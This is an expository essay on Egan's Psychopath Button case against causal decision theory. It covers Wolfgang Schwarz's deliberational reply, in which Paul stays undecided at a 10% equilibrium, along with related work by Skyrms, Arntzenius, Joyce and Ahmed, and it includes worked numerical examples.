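# Wolfgang Schwarz on Egan's Psychopath Button and deliberational causal decision theory

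## Egan's Psychopath Button and the case against causal decision theory

The Psychopath Button is a thought experiment in decision theory, the philosophical study of which choices are rational given an agent's beliefs and desires. It comes from Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, which circulated as a draft in 2005 and was published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007. Egan meant the case to refute causal decision theory, one of the two leading accounts of rational choice. Wolfgang Schwarz is among the philosophers who think the refutation fails.

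In the story, Paul is wondering whether he should press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, and he is confident that he isn't one himself. But he is also confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would far rather live among psychopaths than die. Paul either is a psychopath already or isn't, and pressing the button can't change that.

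### Two ways to score an act

Both rival theories start from the agent's credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome. Both score an act by multiplying the utility of its outcome in each possible state of the world by a credence in that state, then adding the results. They differ in which credence they use.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses states that the act cannot influence, together with the credences the agent has in them at the time of choosing. If S₁ to Sₙ are such states, the causal expected utility of an act A is

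EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(A and S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(A and Sₙ)

and a rational act is one with the highest score. Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces each Cr(S) with Cr(S | A), the credence in the state given that the agent does A. This second score measures how welcome the news would be that one had done A. In Egan's gloss, the best act by EDT is the one that you, or a friend with your interests at heart, would be happiest to learn you had performed.

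The two scores usually agree, but they differ in Newcomb's Problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through it with numbers. A transparent box holds £1,000, and a blue box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the blue box alone or take both. Last night a demon with an excellent record predicted your choice, and she put the million in the blue box only if she expected you to leave the other one. If you are 95% confident in her prediction whichever way you choose, EDT scores taking one box at 950,000 and taking both at 51,000. Yet the contents of the blue box are already settled, and whatever they are, taking both boxes gets you £1,000 more. A friend who could see inside would tell you to take both, whatever she saw. Many philosophers find this decisive and become causal decision theorists. David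 Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, accused the other side of following "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news", by which he meant choosing an act because it would be a good sign, even though it does nothing to bring about the good thing.

### The button with numbers

To turn Paul's problem into arithmetic, take the utilities that Schwarz uses in the blog post *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*:

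| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Pressing the button cannot affect whether Paul is a psychopath, so CDT can treat his being one as a state when calculating expected utility. If his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, pressing has an expected utility of 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = 5, while doing nothing has an expected utility of 0. CDT therefore seems to recommend pressing.

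EDT instead uses Paul's credence that he is a psychopath given that he presses the button. If that credence is 0.95, pressing has an expected utility of 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10 = −85, far below the 0 for not pressing. So EDT, which seemed to go wrong in Newcomb's problem, recommends not pressing here.

These two credences are coherent together only if Paul is nearly sure he won't press. His credence that he is a psychopath can't be smaller than his credence that he is a psychopath who presses, and the latter is 0.95 times his credence that he presses. So his credence in pressing is at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Egan notes a milder constraint of this sort in a footnote to a companion case. The score of 5 therefore applies to someone who expects not to press. Schwarz and James Joyce, both causal decision theorists, deny that CDT recommends pressing, whereas Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT,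 holds that it does.

### Why Egan blames the theory

Egan asks readers to set aside their theoretical commitments and consider whether they would press the button in Paul's position. He expects them to say no, and he supports that answer with the general principle that it is irrational to choose whichever of two options you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He allows that a long shot can be worth taking if the possible gain is large enough. But Paul has little to gain and much to lose, and if he presses, he should expect to lose.

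The word "cause" is important in that principle. When a one-boxer complains that two-boxers end up poor, the causal decision theorist can reply that leaving the £1,000 behind does nothing to put a million in the other box. Someone defending pressing has no such reply. Paul's pressing would be evidence that he is a psychopath, and if he is one, it would also cause his death.

This is why Egan thinks the case counts against CDT itself, rather than against a careless application of it. He was a convert to the theory, and he accepts the slogan that drew him to it: do what you expect will bring about the best results. But he argues that CDT's formula doesn't capture the slogan, because it holds fixed the agent's initial views about what would cause what. This is harmless for most acts, but in a few cases doing the act would itself be strong evidence about what it causes, and the initial views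 leave this evidence out.

CDT can't simply drop the step of holding those views fixed, because that step also gives it its advantage over EDT. In the Smoking Lesion, a standard example, Susan knows that smoking and cancer go together only because a single underlying condition tends to produce both. Smoking does her no harm, and she enjoys it. With the numbers in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* for a case of this type, smoking adds 1 to her utility whether or not she gets cancer, and cancer lowers it by 10. If her credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't, EDT scores smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, which is absurd because abstaining wouldn't protect her from anything. CDT correctly recommends smoking because it ignores what her smoking would indicate about the underlying condition.

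Egan's Murder Lesion changes the example slightly. Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 (because Alfred would find out and react badly), and not shooting 0. She has practised, the gun is accurate, and Alfred is large and slow, so her credence that she would hit if she shot is above one half. But she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim when they shoot. Conditional on her shooting, her credence that a shot would hit is below one half. CDT uses the unconditional credence and favours shooting. It again leaves out what the act would indicate about a lesion, but here the lesion affects whether the act would succeed.

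So the argument has the same form as the one that persuaded people to abandon EDT. The correct theory of rational choice endorses no irrational acts or policies. CDT endorses pressing the button, and so endorses a policy of sometimes doing what one confidently expects to turn out worse. Therefore CDT is not the correct theory. Anyone who gave up EDT because of Susan's cigarettes has already accepted this pattern of reasoning, and can only dispute that pressing is irrational for Paul or that CDT endorses it. In *Egan and Agents*, Daniel Dohrn uses Lewis's ostrich image against him, arguing that Paul has his head in the sand if he presses while ignoring what his pressing would reveal.

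Egan concedes that some people don't share his intuition about Mary, but he reports that nearly everyone shares his intuition about Paul and the button, and he needs only one successful case. Dohrn found the same reaction in informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory. Ralph Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, thought the counterexamples compelling enough to build a new theory around them. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from philosophers, but it would be surprising if a proper survey found many people in favour of pressing. It is less clear what the intuition shows. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argued that if Newcomb's Problem doesn't already refute CDT, then Egan's cases don't either.

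Egan also gives stranger examples in which the foreknowledge is especially clear. Suppose you own a time machine, you are sure there is only one timeline, and you want to save a document that was lost when the library of Alexandria burned. You could smuggle it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. With capable helpers and plenty of time to plan, you may well think that an attempt at prevention would succeed, so long as you have no firm view about which plan you will follow. But you know the fire happened, so you know that any attempt to prevent it will fail. Or suppose a reliable oracle has told you that a rabid dog will bite you. It is sensible to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, but poisoning the neighbours' dogs is a waste of effort. In both examples, Egan argues, CDT lets the agent ignore plainly relevant knowledge when ranking the options. Neither example requires complete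 certainty, since trying to avoid the bite simply becomes a worse plan as the oracle becomes more reliable.

### Could a test of ratifiability help?

One obvious repair is to make an agent check a choice against the evidence that making it provides. Richard Jeffrey, the main architect of EDT, proposed such a test in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. In the causal version, an act is ratifiable if it maximises causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. The test separates deciding from doing. The agent supposes that she has decided on A, adopts the credences that go with that supposition, and then compares doing A with doing something else.

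In Newcomb's Problem the test favours taking both boxes. If you have decided to take only the blue box, the million is probably in it, but taking both would still get you £1,000 more, so the decision fails the test. A decision to take both boxes passes, because the blue box is then probably empty and taking it alone would get you £1,000 less.

Whichever option Paul settles on, the other looks better. With the utilities above, pressing beats doing nothing exactly when his credence in being a psychopath is below 0.1. If he decides to press, that credence rises to about 0.95, so pressing has an expected utility of −85 and doing nothing is better. If he decides to refrain, he gains mild evidence that he is not a psychopath, and the credence falls slightly below its starting point of 0.05. Pressing then has an expected utility of a little over 5, so it is better than doing nothing.

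A rule that permits only ratifiable acts would at least stop CDT from endorsing pressing the button. Egan doesn't think this is enough, because the rule would also forbid refraining, which seems to be the rational choice. A correct theory should endorse refraining.

He therefore considers a more forgiving rule, lexical ratificationism, which always ranks ratifiable acts above unratifiable ones and ranks the acts within each group by evidential score. This works at first. Smoking is ratifiable in Susan's case and abstaining is not, so she may smoke. Neither of Paul's options is ratifiable, so the rule ranks them by evidential score. Pressing the button scores −85 and not pressing it scores 0, so he leaves it alone.

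Egan rejects the lexical rule because of an example from the philosopher Anil Gupta, in which the options are to smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes, or not smoke. Because of the way various lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would tend to be better off with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers would tend to be better off with cigars. Both groups would do worse still by not smoking, while non-smokers tend to be best off as they are. Suppose a typical cigar smoker would get 10 from cigarettes, 5 from cigars and 0 from abstaining; a typical cigarette smoker would get 10 from cigars, 5 from cigarettes and 0 from abstaining; and a typical non-smoker gets 1 from abstaining and 0 from smoking either. Abstaining is the only ratifiable option, so the lexical rule selects it. But consider someone who is fairly sure she is a smoker but unsure which kind. She can be confident of little except that abstaining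 would be the worst option for her, so it seems perverse to tell her to abstain because the other two options are unstable.

Egan concludes that the problem affects every form of ratificationism, since any rule that prioritizes ratifiable acts will lead the agent to the same choice. He doesn't return to EDT, under which Susan should still give up cigarettes for no benefit, and he says he wishes he had another theory to offer.

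### Death in Damascus

Causal decision theorists had known for decades that an agent's options might all be unratifiable. The classic example, *Death in Damascus*, comes from an old story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, but the next day he finds Death at his door. Death explains that their appointment had always been in Aleppo.

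Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. He knows all this, so he would take being in either city as strong evidence that the book names it. Let q be his credence that the book names Aleppo, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. Going to Aleppo then has a causal expected utility of 1 − q, and staying in Damascus has q. If he decides on Aleppo, q rises towards 1 and Damascus looks better, but if he decides on Damascus, q falls towards 0 and Aleppo looks better. This problem and the Psychopath Button are both unstable decision problems, meaning that leaning towards any one act makes another look better.

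The man's two cities, however, are on a par, and hardly anyone feels strongly that one of them is the rational destination. A causal decision theorist can simply say that he is in a hopeless situation. Paul, by contrast, has a safe option, worth 0 whether or not he is a psychopath, and nearly everyone thinks he should take it. The instability was already well known by 2007. Egan added a case in which intuition firmly favors one option and CDT appears to recommend the other.

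## Schwarz's answer that a rational agent stays undecided

Egan scores Paul's options with the credences Paul has before he starts thinking about what to do. In 2021 Schwarz gave two reasons why a causal decision theorist shouldn't do the same.

Suppose pressing is the rational choice and Paul knows he is rational. Then he knows he will press. But he believes only a psychopath would press, so he can no longer be confident that he isn't one, and without that confidence pressing isn't the rational choice. Paul could keep the credences in Egan's story only if he believed he was irrational. Schwarz doubts that norms of ideal rationality apply in any simple way to someone who believes that. He compares Paul to someone who never makes a mistake in finding prime factors but wrongly thinks he often does. It isn't obvious how confident that person should be in the factors he has just worked out.

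Egan could reply that few people are certain of their own rationality. Schwarz's other reason, which also underlies the ratifiability test, doesn't depend on such certainty. A decision to press would be strong evidence that Paul is a psychopath, so once he had made it, pressing would no longer be rational according to CDT. Schwarz admits that one can imagine an agent who learns what he will do only by watching himself do it, and who would miss this evidence. But real people aren't like that, and Schwarz thinks it plausible that ideally rational agents aren't either.

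A decision to refrain is no more stable than a decision to press, so Schwarz concludes that Paul should make neither. He should remain undecided, inclined to each act to a specific degree. CDT still recommends a definite act in almost every realistic problem, but in a few odd ones like this, the best it can recommend is a particular state of indecision.

### The 10% equilibrium

Let p be Paul's credence that he will press. To keep things simple, suppose he is certain that he is a psychopath if he presses and that he isn't if he refrains. His credence that he is a psychopath is then also p. Pressing is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, so

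EU(press) = 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

while doing nothing scores 0. When p is below 0.1, pressing looks better and Paul has a reason to lean towards it. When p is above 0.1, he has a reason to lean away. Only at p = 0.1 do the two options tie, and this is the unique equilibrium: Paul is 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press.

Schwarz doesn't work out what happens when the evidence is less clean, but it takes only a little algebra. Let a be Paul's credence that he is a psychopath given that he presses, and let b be his credence that he is one given that he refrains, with a larger than b. His overall credence that he is a psychopath is ap + b(1 − p). The options tie when this equals 0.1, so

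p = (0.1 − b)/(a − b)

The problem is unstable only if b < 0.1 < a. If b is above 0.1, Paul can decide to refrain, because he will still think pressing is too risky after he decides. If a is below 0.1, he can decide to press. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, p is about 0.06.

In every unstable version with these payoffs, Paul ends up 10% confident that he is a psychopath. The values of a and b determine how inclined to press he must be to reach that confidence. Higher stakes reduce the inclination. In the simple version, if death were worth −1,000 instead of −90, p would fall to about 0.01. So when pressing could be disastrous, Schwarz's answer comes close to Egan's verdict that Paul should refrain, though it still leaves him with some inclination to press.

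### Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce

Brian Skyrms developed the model behind this answer, most fully in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). His agent calculates expected utilities with her present credences, becomes slightly more confident that she will do whichever act looks better, adjusts her other credences to match, and calculates again. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) gives a simple version for two acts, in which the agent's credence in an act rises at a rate proportional to its advantage over the other.

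When Paul's credence that he will press is p = 0.05, pressing scores 5 and doing nothing scores 0. Suppose each point of advantage for pressing raises p by 0.002. Then p rises by 0.01 to 0.06. His credence that he is a psychopath rises with it, so pressing now scores only 4. The next step raises p to 0.068, and the steps keep shrinking as p approaches 0.1. If he had started at p = 0.5, pressing would have scored −40, and p would have dropped to 0.42 and kept falling toward 0.1.

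The steps have to be small. If each unit of advantage moved Paul's credence by 0.02, he would jump from 0.05 to 0.15, back to 0.05, and so on forever. Skyrms's continuous version of the process avoids this. Armendt notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) that separate steps can also lead to equilibrium if the agent's adjustments become weaker over time.

Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, applied Skyrms's model to Egan's case. He has no strong intuition that pushing the button is wrong, but it bothers him that Johnny, his version of Paul, would regret any decision as soon as he made it. Johnny values death at −100 and a world without psychopaths at 10. His credence that he is a psychopath starts at 0.01, but it is 0.9 given that he pushes and 0 given that he doesn't. Pushing has an expected utility of 8.9 before he decides to push and −89 afterwards. He reaches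 equilibrium when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence that he will push is 10/99. (Arntzenius prints −80 instead of −89, and gives the equilibrium credences as 9/110 and 10/110. These look like slips, because at the printed credences pushing would still be worth 1.) Arntzenius doesn't insist that a rational agent goes through Skyrms's steps. He suggests that an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium already, and that the steps only help us see that an equilibrium exists.

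James Joyce, in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), argued more directly that Egan misapplies the theory. As Armendt explains the argument, Joyce holds that before choosing, an agent must take account of any relevant information he can get for free. Deliberation provides such information, and in an unstable problem it keeps providing more until he reaches equilibrium. CDT's real verdict is therefore the one it gives at equilibrium, and Egan applies the theory before the agent has reached that point.

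These philosophers agree that the options tie at equilibrium but disagree about what Paul may do next. Joyce lets him pick either, as a shopper picks one of two identical tins of soup. Khan adds that if Paul has a random device, Joyce also lets him use it to carry out a mixed act, pressing with a set probability. Skyrms gives the agent only the pure acts, so in Khan's description the agent remains undecided. Arntzenius tells Paul which credences to have but doesn't judge pressing or refraining.

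Schwarz's post on Egan's case cites Skyrms and Arntzenius but not Joyce, and his view is stricter than Joyce's. In the comments on *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, another post from 2021, Schwarz distinguishes choosing an act, which involves forming an intention to do it, from merely performing it. On his view, only a ratifiable act can be a rational choice. Neither of Paul's acts is ratifiable, so Paul can't rationally pick one to break the tie. This fits what Schwarz says about deciding, because if Paul picked pressing, he would have new evidence that he was a psychopath, and the tie would be gone.

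Paul will eventually either press the button or not, but on this view he can't rationally choose either. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked Schwarz whether it is then permissible to perform, though not to choose, an act that the agent gives some probability in the best equilibrium. Schwarz seemed to agree. If so, a rational Paul may find himself pressing the button, though he could never rationally decide to press it.

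### What happens in an undecided mind

An agent who performs an act without choosing it needs some other way of getting from indecision to action. *Lost memories and useless coins* (Schwarz 2015) discusses the absentminded driver, who must take the second exit but can't tell, on reaching an exit, whether it is the first or the second. Schwarz assumed there that indecision is a distinctive psychological state in which a chancy, sub-personal process selects the act, meaning a process that belongs to the agent's cognitive system but doesn't respond to his reasons. On this view, Paul would have full control over being 10% inclined to press, but only probabilistic control over whether he presses.

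For Arntzenius, being undecided is just having certain credences about what one will do at the end of a rational deliberation. He rejects the idea that an agent decides to act with certain probabilities, because it seems to require a chance device in the brain that people don't have. Someone who had an adjustable device like this would also face a different decision problem, with every possible setting as an option. But if Arntzenius is right, decision theory evaluates credences about acts and not the acts themselves, which he admits is "odd, to say the least".

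In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz finds that unacceptable. He wants decision theory to connect an agent's beliefs and desires with behaviour, and to serve as instructions for building an ideal agent. One could add to Arntzenius's account that an agent acts once she is certain what she will do. That would cover problems with a ratifiable act, but it would leave Paul's behaviour unspecified, because he is never certain. If a sub-personal process settles what he does, he presses the button with a probability of 0.1.

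This gives a reason to want such a process but doesn't show that people have one. It also raises the question of what the state of indecision is worth, particularly if someone can foresee how the process will turn out. Skyrms values this state as the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by the agent's inclinations. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utilities in many such cases, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

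### Why Schwarz stopped calling indecision an option

Schwarz had earlier tried treating indecision itself as something an agent can choose. *Back to ratificationism?*, a 2014 post, starts with a choice between a black box and a white one. If a near-perfect predictor expected you to take the black box, she put $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white one. If she expected you to take the white box, she put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. Neither choice is ratifiable. Schwarz describes the equilibrium without calculating it. It is an inclination of about 99.9% towards the white box, at which each box has an expected value of about $999.

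EDT recommends the black box, since $2 is better news than $1. Schwarz thinks this is as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's Problem. An agent about to take the black box is almost certain that the white one holds a million dollars, and she knows that her choice has no effect on the contents. His point also applies to Paul, though less dramatically. Once Paul has decided not to press the button, he is confident that pressing it would have rid the world of psychopaths at little risk.

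Now suppose you can also leave both boxes closed and receive one cent, and that the predictor put nothing in either if she expected this. Leaving both closed is the only ratifiable act, yet opening either one would get you at least a dollar unless she had predicted that you would open neither. A rule that permits only ratifiable acts therefore leads to a terrible choice, as it did for Gupta's smoker. To fix this, Schwarz proposed that an agent's options are her possible decisions, and that these include states of indecision. Being undecided between the black and white boxes is then a ratifiable option. It is worth about $999 to someone who adopts it, so a rule to choose the best ratifiable option selects it over the one cent.

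This also let him do without Skyrms's small steps, which he had doubts about. He couldn't see why finding that an act looks better should make it rational to become very slightly more confident of doing it. And an agent who began almost certain that she would leave both boxes would stay there, although Schwarz granted that this is an implausible place to begin. An agent who compares the equilibria and goes straight to the best one avoids this problem. Still, he wasn't entirely convinced, and wondered what an agent should do if someone punished indecision or if she simply disliked leaving things open.

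Schwarz later gave up the idea that indecision is an option. In *Objects of Choice*, published in *Mind*, he argued that an agent's options can't be acts of will or intentions, which counts against treating decisions rather than acts as the options. By 2021, in his reply to Gallow, he said explicitly that a state of indecision is not choosable, though he still believed it can be the rational end of deliberation. An agent who has a coin can choose to toss it, so tossing it is a further option, but being undecided is just the condition she is in when no option is rationally choosable.

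### Who defends "orthodox" CDT?

Critics often call the theory that Egan attacks "orthodox CDT" and treat the deliberational version as a departure from it. Schwarz objects to this label. If orthodox CDT uses the credences an agent has before deliberating, it allows her to choose an act even when she knows, at the moment of choice, that another act is guaranteed to be better. He says he knows of nobody who has defended that view, and suggests calling it "strawman CDT".

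Gallow replied in the comments that the orthodox view permits an act at a given time if and only if the act maximises expected utility at that time, so it isn't specifically about credences before deliberation. It therefore does not permit a man who is confident that he will go to Aleppo to go there, whether before, during or after deliberation. On the deliberational view, by contrast, only expected utilities in equilibrium matter. Gallow named Armendt as a defender of the orthodox view and said he had heard people defend even the pre-deliberation version in conversation.

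Schwarz accepted Gallow's definition but thought only one of those times matters. If you face a choice tomorrow and will learn tonight which option is better, it makes no practical difference that both are permissible today. He would define orthodox CDT as permitting an act only if it maximises expected utility at the time of choice, which he equates with the end of deliberation.

A real disagreement remains about agents who stop deliberating early. Armendt discusses it using Mary, Egan's would-be assassin. CDT endorses shooting given her initial beliefs. Once she realises that she is about to shoot, and so probably has the lesion, it endorses refraining. Each endorsement is correct for the beliefs she has at the time, and Egan mistakenly holds the theory to the earlier one after Mary's beliefs have changed. If Mary reaches equilibrium, she can just pick. If time runs out first, she should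 act on the beliefs she has, because further thought has drawbacks.

It follows that a Paul who acts at once, with Egan's credences, is right to press by Armendt's standard. Schwarz can deny this for anyone whose decision affects his own beliefs before he acts. But for someone with no access to his own deliberation, CDT does seem to give the advice Egan objects to, and Schwarz has to rely on the claim that ideally rational agents don't lack this access.

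Armendt also suggests that people share Egan's intuition because they take one step of deliberation, notice that shooting has begun to look bad, and stop. If they took one more step, they would see that a person who refrains probably lacks the lesion and would probably hit. Joyce suspects that the intuition comes from framing and loss aversion instead. Egan found that people agreed about Paul more readily than about Mary, and Paul stands to lose nine times what he could gain, whereas Mary's possible gain and loss are equal. This difference fits Joyce's suggestion better than Armendt's, although we would also expect it if pressing were simply the worse mistake.

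### When there is more than one equilibrium

Paul's problem has a single equilibrium, but other problems have several. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, gives an example. You may take one of three boxes. One is transparent and always holds £100. A demon with great predictive powers has filled the other two according to what she expected you to do.

| | She predicted red | She predicted green | She predicted transparent |
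|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If you think the three predictions equally likely, red looks best, with an expected value of about £103. But as you lean towards red, green becomes more attractive, and if you then lean too far towards green, red looks better again. Schwarz leaves readers to work out the equilibrium. Let r be your credence that the demon predicted red, and suppose you have ruled out transparent. Red is worth 120r + 90(1 − r) and green 130r + 70(1 − r), which are equal when r = 2/3. You are therefore in equilibrium when you are inclined two-thirds to red and one-third to green. Either box is then worth £110, more than the £100 in the transparent one.

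Deciding on the transparent box is also an equilibrium. The demon will have predicted it, all three boxes will hold £100, and neither of the others will look better. But this equilibrium is fragile, and where you end up depends on your initial inclinations. If you are 98% inclined to transparent and 1% to each of the others, red is worth £100.10, and Skyrms's process will lead you away from transparent. If the other 2% is all on green instead, red and green are both worth less than £100, and the process will take you back to transparent.

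Schwarz defines two rules for such problems. *Permissive CDT* allows an agent to choose an act if and only if it maximises causal expected utility on the supposition that she chooses it. Any act that passes this test is allowed, however many others also pass, so you may take the transparent box. *Best-equilibrium CDT* allows only the best of the acts that pass, ranked by the expected utility each has on the supposition that the agent chooses it.

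Strictly, that definition covers only options, and transparent is the only ratifiable option here. But in his discussion of Egan's case, Schwarz applies the same preference to all stable states of deliberation, including states of indecision. You should then remain undecided between red and green, because £110 is more than £100. Arntzenius adds a similar condition to his own theory, because it would seem unfortunate for an ideally rational person to be in an equilibrium when a better one exists.

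It is less clear that a causal decision theorist is entitled to this preference. The demon has already filled the boxes, and moving from one equilibrium to the other won't put any more money in them. As Schwarz observes, a better equilibrium is better because it carries better news about the agent's options. Lewis accused one-boxers in Newcomb's Problem of managing the news. Best-equilibrium CDT doesn't go that far, since it never recommends an act that looks worse than another at the time of choice, but it does use good news to decide between equilibria.

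## Ahmed's objections and Schwarz's replies

Arif Ahmed argues that CDT is committed to pressing the button, in which case Schwarz's ranking of equilibria would matter little to Paul's decision. In *Push the Button* (2012), Ahmed claimed that anyone who accepts Egan's intuition about Paul must give up the transitivity of preference in another problem. (Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.) Ahmed found that untenable, so he concluded that the intuition is wrong and does not refute CDT. He returned to the argument in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which defends EDT. He rejects CDT there for other reasons, but still denies that its supporters can avoid pressing by appealing to deliberation.

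### A second button with a small fee

Call Egan's button A. Ahmed adds a button B, which also kills all psychopaths. Pressing B is no evidence that Paul is a psychopath, but it costs a small fee. With a fee of 1, the payoffs are:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | 10 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Paul can only press B or do nothing. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath, so everyone can agree that he should press B. Now suppose he must press either A or B. This is a Newcomb problem, because pressing A is bad news but leaves him better off by 1 whether or not he is a psychopath. CDT therefore recommends A. Paul's choice in Egan's story is between A and doing nothing, and if A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing, then A should be better than doing nothing.

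Schwarz replies that pressing A doesn't have the same value in each problem. If Paul has to press A or B and knows that he follows CDT, he can predict that he will press A, so he becomes confident that he is a psychopath and expects −90. He still presses A, because B would bring −91. If he can instead press A or do nothing, he ends up in the 10% equilibrium, where pressing A is worth 0.

Schwarz also finds the forced choice between A and B strange. The psychopaths die either way, so it is hard to see why saving the fee would be a sign of psychopathy. The story makes sense only if psychopaths tend to be causal decision theorists.

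Has Schwarz answered the argument, or has he only repeated that Paul's beliefs change with his options? It helps to write down the values in each problem, taking 0.05 as Paul's credence that he is a psychopath when only B is on offer:

| Options | Credence that he is a psychopath | Press A | Press B | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or nothing | 0.1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| B or nothing | 0.05 | – | 4 | 0 |
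| A or B | nearly 1 | −90 | −91 | – |

A beats B at any credence. B beats doing nothing only if Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is below 0.09, and in the 10% equilibrium it isn't. Paul's preferences are therefore never cyclic at any one time. If we held his credence at 0.05 throughout, A would score 5 and B would score 4, so CDT would recommend pressing A. But Egan's original calculation already gave that result without B. The extra button was meant to create a problem for someone whose beliefs respond to deliberation, and it doesn't. In a review of Ahmed's book, Weirich (2015) offers causalists a similar reply, that transitivity applies only while the grounds of preference stay the same, and a new set of options can change them.

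A tougher version of the argument offers all three options at once. Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, develops it with boxes and a firebomb, then applies it to the buttons. B can't be the rational choice, since A is better. Doing nothing can't be either, he argues, because whatever favoured B over doing nothing before A was available still does. That leaves A, unless every option is irrational. Taking away B, an inferior option, can't make A worse than doing nothing. Noonan shares Egan's intuition, so he draws the opposite conclusion to Ahmed's, that you shouldn't take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem if doing so commits you to pressing A.

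With three options, Schwarz says Paul should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press A. B then scores −1, so Paul has no inclination to press it. Noonan anticipates something like this in a footnote, insisting that the old case for B remains available even to someone who comes to believe he will choose the equivalent of A. But that case relies on the low probability of disaster given that one chooses B, and two-boxers already reject evaluating options by such conditional credences. A causalist instead compares B with doing nothing using Paul's actual credences, which include some probability that he is a psychopath about to press A.

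Schwarz's answer still has an awkward consequence. Paul should press B if it is the only button, but if A is also available, he shouldn't press B, even though he can't rationally choose A. EDT tells him to pay the fee and press B, and if only those who press A are psychopaths, people who press B do very well. One-boxers make the same complaint against causalists when they ask why two-boxers aren't rich, and causalists can give the same reply. The reply is harder to accept here, because Paul could seemingly escape his predicament for a small fee.

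### Ninety per cent sure and indifferent

Ahmed also attacks Arntzenius's account of the equilibrium, on which Paul is 90% confident that he won't press the button but is indifferent between pressing and not pressing. Ahmed asks how Paul could be so confident if nothing in his preferences favours either act, and suggests that he would have to have given up his agency.

Schwarz answers with Buridan's Ass, the old example of a donkey between two equally appealing stacks of hay. In that position, you could simply resolve to go to one stack. You would then be confident about where you were going, even though you still liked both stacks equally.

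This shows that confidence and indifference are compatible, but the donkey is confident because it has made a resolution. Paul hasn't made one, and if he did, his options would no longer be tied. They also tie only if he is exactly 90% confident, and something has to make that the right figure.

Schwarz's second and more important suggestion is that an unstable problem may leave the agent with "reduced agency", because a sub-personal process selects the act. If the probabilities of that process match Paul's state of indecision, his 90% confidence is an accurate belief about its outcome. Schwarz thus largely accepts Ahmed's description of Paul but denies that it refutes the theory.

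In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2018) defends CDT differently, arguing that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions. Even if Bales is right, the reply to Ahmed commits Schwarz to saying that Paul controls his inclinations without fully controlling what he does. This is easier to accept for the donkey, which loses nothing by going either way, than for Paul, who may die if he presses the button.

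### A one-in-ten chance of pressing

Egan's readers think Paul should leave the button alone, but on Schwarz's account he can't rationally decide to do so. If a sub-personal process resolves his indecision, there is a one-in-ten chance that he will press it. In the simple version of the case, only psychopaths press, so this is also the chance that he will die. For Paul, the expected value of the outcome is therefore 0.1 × (−90) = −9, whereas for someone certain to refrain it would be 0.

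Raising the stakes doesn't remove this gap. If death is worth −1,000, Paul's inclination to press falls to about 1%, but the expected loss is about 9.9. As death gets worse, its probability falls, and the expected loss approaches 10, the value of a world without psychopaths.

Schwarz can reply that this concerns only what Paul's act is evidence for, not what it causes. Refraining wouldn't make Paul any less likely to be a psychopath, and at equilibrium neither act has the higher causal expected utility. This reply is consistent, but it is hard to accept for anyone who shares Egan's intuition, because the theory doesn't allow Paul to settle on an option he knows is harmless.

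Weirich suggests that CDT could keep its usual way of evaluating acts but add a separate principle of choice, based on an act's expected utility given that the agent performs it. This principle would favour refraining, but without some restriction it would also favour taking one box in Newcomb's Problem, since a million dollars is likely given that you take one box.

Another possibility is that the intuition isn't really about instability. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that aversion to risk may help to explain it. He uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which starts with an act's worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. Solomon squares the probability, so that a 95% chance of the better outcome counts as only about 90%. His Paul values death at −1,000 and a world without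 psychopaths at 100. With a credence of 0.05 that he is a psychopath, ordinary CDT scores pressing at 45. The risk-averse version gives

−1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25

so he should refrain.

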